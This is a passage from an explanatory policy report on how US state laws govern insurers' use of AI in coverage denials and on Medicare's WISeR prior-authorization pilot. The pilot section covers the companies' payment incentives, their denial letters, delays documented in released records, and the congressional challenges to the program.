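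The person can also correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have someone reconsider the decision. The reviewer must consider the original evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output, and have the authority to change the decision, and must not "default to the system output". This standard for human review is more demanding than a ban on using AI as the sole basis for a decision.

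However, the law treats insurers as complying if they are subject to an older Colorado law on unfair discrimination by algorithms. It also exempts health plans and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from most of its requirements. These organizations only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, except in a few situations such as decisions about financial assistance.

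*Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) describes the law as a lighter replacement for a 2024 law. It drops that law's requirements for risk management programs and annual impact assessments. Colorado's insurance commissioner may still write rules on what insurers must disclose to consumers, so the state could later require a similar explanation in denial notices.

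A proposal before the Louisiana Legislature would have let patients who appeal get copies of all documents about the AI used in their case. It would also have banned using AI to review a denial that had involved AI. Louisiana is not among the seven states on Becker's list of new laws.

### Checking accuracy

California, Washington, Alabama and Colorado require periodic reviews of the AI's performance or results. The laws don't set a minimum accuracy or require insurers to publish what they find. They also don't define "accurate", so a model could score well by repeating an insurer's past mistakes.

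KFF describes how some algorithms used patients' health care costs to measure how much care they needed. Black patients often had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithms greatly underestimated their needs. A review that checked only whether the algorithms predicted costs accurately would have missed this problem.

Alabama's law makes the check especially easy to pass. An insurer can satisfy most of its duties with an attestation from an authorized representative, who may reasonably rely on internal policies and outside vendors. The insurer could therefore accept a vendor's assurance that a tool is accurate without testing it on the insurer's own members.

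### Inspection by regulators

The Texas insurance commissioner may inspect a company's use of automated systems "at any time", without receiving a complaint. California lets its regulators inspect the tool itself. Washington's provision is narrower and makes the insurer's policies and procedures for using AI open to audit. An auditor could confirm that a policy requires human review without learning how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

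The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) will make inspections easier by requiring AI systems to keep audit logs and other records. Inspectors need records like these to rerun a denial with one fact changed. Insurers must also tell state agencies where in the review process they use AI and whether a person must approve each denial.

One problem with the Colorado law is that it borrows its definition of AI from a section of state law that SB 26-189 has since rewritten. That section now excludes tools that people use only to summarize, organize or draft material for human review. An insurer might therefore argue that its record-summarizing software does not have to keep logs, even though a summary can influence the reviewer.

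Regulators may also have few people to do the work. According to a May 2026 estimate published by the Colorado General Assembly (2026), the bill would require no additional state spending or staff.

### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, which state insurance departments can issue as their own guidance. At least 25 states had done so by early April 2026, according to KFF. The bulletin covers every kind of state-regulated insurance, from car to health.

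Under the bulletin, decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law. Insurers should have written policies on how they use AI and controls to reduce the risk of harm to consumers. Regulators can ask how a company or its vendor developed a model, how the company tested it, and what results it has produced. This gives regulators in states without an AI law a basis for investigating. But the bulletin describes how existing duties apply and does not give patients a new right to an explanation.

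The commissioners have also been developing a standard set of questions, called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, for examiners to use with insurers. The questions cover how widely a company uses AI, how it manages the risks, and what data its high-risk systems use.

### Penalties and enforcement

California can fine an insurer for each failure to comply, and a willful violation by a health plan is a crime. Alabama is more lenient. For a first violation, its insurance department can impose a plan to correct the problem. It can fine an insurer only when violations recur often enough to indicate a general business practice, and in those cases it can also suspend or revoke the insurer's license. The fine is at most $5,000, while CVS expected a stricter setting on one model to save it millions of dollars.

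California is also unusual in requiring its managed care regulator to check for compliance during periodic on-site surveys of health plans and to discuss the results in its reports. Texas allows its commissioner to inspect but doesn't require it. Alabama's department needs reasonable grounds to suspect a violation before it can begin the process that leads to a penalty.

Most of these laws have had little time to produce results. By early December 2026, Washington's had been in force for six months and Alabama's for two, while those in Utah and Colorado had not yet taken effect. Regulators with the power to inspect software will also find problems only if they use that power and ask the right questions, as Connecticut's review of PxDx letters showed.

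### People the laws don't cover

ERISA probably prevents these laws from protecting workers in self-funded employer plans. Illinois expressly excludes such plans from its downcoding law. Washington did extend its rules to health plans for public employees.

ERISA requires employers to act in their members' interest and monitor the companies they hire. KFF notes that courts and regulators have rarely applied this duty to health plans, and members who sued over it have not succeeded so far. An employer could still use its contract with the claims administrator to demand audit logs or individual review of denials.

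Federal Medicare law overrides many state rules too, so the new laws probably do little for the Medicare Advantage patients whose length of stay nH Predict estimates. SB 1120 applies to California's Medicaid program only if the state gets any federal approvals it needs and does not put federal funding at risk. Washington's legislators wrote that they intend to extend their protections to Medicaid plans run by insurers "as soon as feasible".

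### The federal push to override state AI laws

The Trump administration wants Congress to replace many state AI laws with national standards, arguing that differing state requirements make the United States less competitive. In 2025, congressional Republicans tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. That December, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy. In its 2026 legislative framework, the administration recommended overriding "cumbersome" state AI laws while keeping states' traditional powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers.

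KFF says it is unclear whether laws on coverage review would survive. States have long regulated health insurance, and the framework seems to allow some of their consumer protections to remain. A single national standard could be simpler for patients and insurers, but KFF warns that the current deregulatory agenda could lead to lax oversight. Some have suggested that the Food and Drug Administration should evaluate insurers' algorithms before they are used, as it does with AI in medical devices.

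Insurers still have to comply with the state laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. California's rule reserving medical denials for clinicians looks safer than some others because it predates the state's AI law, so the state could defend it as ordinary insurance regulation. Utah's disclosure requirement and Colorado's audit log requirement apply specifically to AI, which makes them easier to override or block. They are also among the few rules that would help outsiders find out where an insurer used AI.

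## Medicare's WISeR program, in which technology companies review requests

State laws regulate software that insurers have already chosen, but in Medicare's WISeR program the federal government chose the technology companies itself. Before the program began, CMS wrote the companies' duties into agreements, including a duty to explain denials, and it could monitor the companies from the start.

### How the program works

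WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, is a six-year test in traditional Medicare that began in January 2026. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud, waste or inappropriate use, such as epidural steroid injections for pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. It excludes emergency care and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk.

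A different company reviews the requests in each of six states: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. In some states, fewer than 13 services are subject to review. Virtix Health's *WISeR*, a page for doctors' offices, lists 12 and leaves out skin substitutes, which the program includes only where a local Medicare rule on them is in force.

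Doctors can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays it. If they treat first, they have 45 days to send the medical records the company asks for. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company should normally decide within three days of receiving a request, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. The regional contractor that processes Medicare claims then pays or denies the bill according to the company's decision.

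The companies must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, which are public. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes the aim as approving requests automatically wherever possible and having a clinician review every denial. According to the guide, the clinician does a medical review to "confirm" that the request does not meet the criteria. That wording suggests that the clinician signs off on a result that software or other staff have already proposed. The guide does not require clinicians to form their own view before seeing the software's output, although experiments suggest that wrong advice can sway even experienced reviewers.

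### How a denial earns money

Medicare normally reimburses its regional contractors for reviewing claims. WISeR companies instead receive a share of the spending that their denials prevent. They earn nothing for an approval, and they bear the cost of every review.

For a denied prior authorization request, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare recently paid for that service in the area. It subtracts a discount for the share of claims that Medicare was already denying on medical grounds before WISeR. The company can receive 25% of the remainder, adjusted for its quality score:

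payment = average spending × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

(An earlier figure of up to 20%, which Courthouse News quoted, is lower than the rate in the May 2026 guide.)

Suppose that a service costs Medicare $4,000 on average and the discount is 5%. The company's payment for one denial would then be:

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 100% | 100% | $950.00 |
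| 60% to 84% | 95% | $902.50 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $855.00 |

The quality score partly reflects how accurate and timely the company's decisions are. In this example, a company with 1,000 denials would lose $95,000 by falling from the best band to the worst. It could make up the loss with about 111 more denials if none were later reversed. The score is therefore a weak deterrent to wrongful denials.

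CMS also relies on payment rules and audits as safeguards. The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* limits a company to one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request. The company loses that payment if it later approves a resubmission or if the denial is overturned on appeal. CMS argues that this gives the company a reason to decide correctly the first time, since it pays for each new review. CMS also says it will audit decisions, and it can withhold payments or remove a company from the program.

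Losing payment after a reversal is a much stronger penalty than the quality score, but it depends on someone contesting the denial. If a doctor gives up after a wrongful denial, the company keeps the full payment unless an audit leads CMS to act. Companies could also be paid for denying requests because of incomplete paperwork. The guide allows them to deny requests that contain technical errors, and its conditions for payment do not clearly exclude those denials. However, CMS's summary of the payment method describes payment only for requests that fail to meet coverage criteria.

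### What a denial letter must contain

The company sends its decision to the doctor or other provider, with a copy to the patient. It can use a CMS template or write its own, which CMS must approve. A letter denying prior authorization must include at least:

- a detailed explanation of the decision;
- a tracking number for the request, and instructions for using it on a bill;
- a statement that the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, with faster review in urgent cases;
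- instructions for requesting a conversation with one of the company's clinicians, called a peer-to-peer review;
- an explanation that the doctor can provide the service anyway, in which case Medicare will deny the claim and the usual appeal rights will apply.

When the companies deny a service, they must also tell doctors about clinically appropriate alternatives. That could prevent the guesswork dermatologists described after receiving letters that named no alternative.

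The guide doesn't define "detailed", and it doesn't expressly require facts about the patient, the reviewer's name or the software's recommendation. In Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice*, which contains questions and answers from a webinar, someone suggested giving the reviewer's name, specialty and time of review. Virtix replied that doctors could ask its physicians about their background during a peer-to-peer conversation.

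A doctor who is given a specific reason can address it well in a resubmission. Virtix says some Medicare rules require proof that the patient has already tried other treatments. If a letter lists this proof as missing, the doctor can send the relevant notes and may get an approval within days. Cohere Health tells doctors to check their request against the coverage rule cited in the letter before they resubmit it. A doctor who thinks the reviewer misread the file can ask to speak with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. The company must then decide within 24 hours of the conversation.

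But the same company decides the resubmission, and the guide does not require a different clinician to decide it. An outside appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the service and Medicare has denied the claim. Before providing the service, the doctor must give the patient a form warning that Medicare may not pay. Few patients are likely to risk the price of an implanted nerve stimulator to get an independent opinion, so for expensive procedures the resubmission may be the only practical remedy. Resubmitting is of little use if the letter never arrives or gives no reason.

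### The released records

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 under the federal freedom of information law. In September, it published about 1,000 pages of records, which Cohen (2026) summarized in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. More than 800 further pages followed on October 27, according to Cohen and Guariglia (2026) in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*.

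The October release includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies during the program's first three months. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters and the companies' replies.

| Company | Date of CMS's letter | Problem | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6 | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
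| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20 | Its online portal was still not working after an extended deadline of February 5 | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27 | It had sent no decision letters on prior authorization to doctors or patients | Said the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix, Washington | March 17 | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its denial patterns raised questions | None in the release |

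Zyter said it had joined the program about a month after the others and had met the deadlines since February 28. Its claim that clinical review was unaffected may be true, but that would mean the company could complete its reviews without telling anyone the results or the reasons. Even a correct decision is of little use to a doctor waiting to schedule a procedure if it never arrives.

The blank letters at Virtix are harder to interpret. A denial letter without an explanation would be a serious fault, because the doctor would not know what to resubmit. But a letter can also be incomplete because it lacks a tracking number, which the regional contractor issues. Virtix says doctors can download a letter before that number is available. Hanson does not distinguish between these faults or say how many of the letters were denials.

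According to EFF, the September records show that two companies together denied more than 20,000 prior authorization requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. Virtix's denial rate looks high beside traditional Medicare's 22.9% for fiscal year 2024, but the comparison is rough because WISeR covers different services, which CMS chose partly because it suspected overuse. Doctors were also new to the paperwork, and the totals may count a request again each time a doctor resubmits it. The rate doesn't show how many of Virtix's denials were wrong, but it is a good reason to re-examine a sample of them.

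Delays appear throughout the records. One status report mentions a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In March survey responses about Innovaccer, one provider described watching three patients cry at the bedside while they waited for decisions on a procedure to repair fractured vertebrae. Another had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The company planned to approve every request until the software was ready. It told CMS that since the start date would not move, "auto-affirming is the only path available". Some features were still unfinished in April.

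Approving every request was a relatively safe way to handle unfinished software because it could not produce wrongful denials. But Innovaccer would earn nothing from those decisions, and Medicare would save nothing. The plan evidently did not guarantee fast answers, given the complaints from Ohio in March. EFF's account does not include the number of requests the company approved this way.

### Effects on patients

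Reports from the states give some idea of what happened to individual patients, which CMS's letters do not show. In April 2026, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the results. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. The sample is small and the hospitals benefit from less paperwork, but the delays match those described in CMS's own records.

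The Washington State Medical Association also complained to CMS about long waits and trouble getting into the company's portal. According to WSMA (2026), some practices could not get paid even though they had valid approvals.

In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), Oklahoma rancher Bill Curry describes driving two and a half hours to a clinic for his regular spinal injection and learning there that he now needed approval. He had to make the trip again about a month later, and spent ten hours on the road in total.

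There are also reports of wrongful denials. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the program, cites patients whom the Seattle Times interviewed. One lost coverage of a treatment that had let him walk without pain, and another needed more than two months to overturn a mistaken denial. These cases suggest that some denials in Washington were wrong, but they cannot show how often this happened or whether software contributed.

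### The corrective action against Virtix

About six months into the program, CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), an alert from the law firm Parker Poe, attributes the order to missed 72-hour deadlines for both prior authorization and reviews before payment. HEALTH CARE un-covered called the order CMS's first acknowledgment of WISeR's failures, but records released later show that CMS had already demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer in February.

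CMS had found two problems at Virtix, late decisions and questionable denial patterns. Anyone with the dates can count late decisions, but finding out whether unusual denial patterns reflect wrongful denials requires reading medical records. The public accounts do not explain what the patterns were or whether CMS resolved its concerns about them.

Virtix Health says that software does not deny care by itself. Its *WISeR Model*, an update for doctors' offices, states that a board-certified, licensed physician reviews every denial. That would meet the program's rule on human review, but the statement does not specify how long the physician spends on a case or how often the physician disagrees with the software.

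### What CMS could and could not see

CMS found the first problems quickly, sending its letter to Genzeon five weeks after the launch. The families suing UnitedHealth waited more than two years for an order opening the insurer's internal records. CMS was faster partly because WISeR companies do not control all the records of their own work. The regional contractor issues a tracking number for each request, and the company must send its decision to that contractor. The contractors reported to CMS on the number of requests, technical faults and the timeliness of decisions.

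Doctors' complaints could reveal problems that these counts missed. CMS cited multiple complaints in its letter to Virtix about blank letters and denial patterns. A contractor's system might record that Virtix had decided a case on time, but the doctor could see that the letter had no explanation. Complaints help only if CMS or the company deals with them, and CMS told Zyter that Zyter might lack adequate processes for handling them.

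Requiring a letter also helped CMS supervise the companies, whether or not it affected their decisions. CMS could count Genzeon's cases that had no letter and demand that the company clear them, without judging whether any patient needed the treatment.

None of this tests whether an explanation gives the actual reason for a decision. A letter could arrive within three days and cite the correct rule even if the clinician had relied on a software summary that left out the proof of earlier treatment. To detect such an omission, CMS would need the full file and a record of what the clinician saw.

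EFF had asked for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy, bias or invented information. The inventory on EFF's case page lists agreements, applications and a guide to quality measures, but no such tests and no results from audits of individual decisions. CMS is still releasing records, so such tests may exist. For now, outsiders do not know what data the companies trained their models on or how often clinicians reject a recommended denial.

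CMS is well placed to find out more because, to calculate payments, it has to identify which denials the companies reversed after a resubmission within 120 days. For requests decided in the program's first three months, that period ended in late July 2026. CMS could publish those reversals by company and service, along with the number of denials that nobody contested. Reversals are an unreliable measure of mistakes, so CMS would still need to audit a random sample of cases.

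CMS could also compare companies, since several of the 13 services have national coverage rules that apply in all six states. If one company denied far more requests for the same nerve stimulator than another did, the cause could be different patients, worse paperwork or stricter review. Giving the same files to clinicians at both companies, with and without the software's recommendation, would help separate these explanations. CMS could propose such a test without a new state law or court order because it already has agreements with all the companies.

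### The dispute in Congress

Four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before it began. The health department argued that the notice announcing WISeR was only guidance. GAO disagreed in its May 12 decision, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), finding that the notice was a rule because it imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect whether Medicare pays their claims. GAO did not assess the companies' software or the quality of their decisions.

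The decision allowed opponents to seek repeal under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules through a special procedure. The Senate rejected that attempt in July by a party-line vote of 46 to 50, according to Olsen (2026) in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

Opposition came from both parties. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had backed a ban on federal spending on WISeR. Olsen (2026), in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, linked this step to lawmakers' concern about delayed care. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the committee's vote on the ban was unanimous. The spending bill then stalled, and Congress passed a temporary funding law that left the program running.

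Democrats also pressed CMS for more information about the program, Olsen (2026) reported in June in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*. Their request came four months before CMS's warnings to the companies became public.

In early December 2026, WISeR was still operating in all six states. The temporary funding law expires on December 11, which gives opponents another chance to add a ban to a spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in later years, and a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport as possible additions. A missing letter or an 83-day wait could do much more harm with those services than with the current ones, which CMS chose partly because they are not emergencies.
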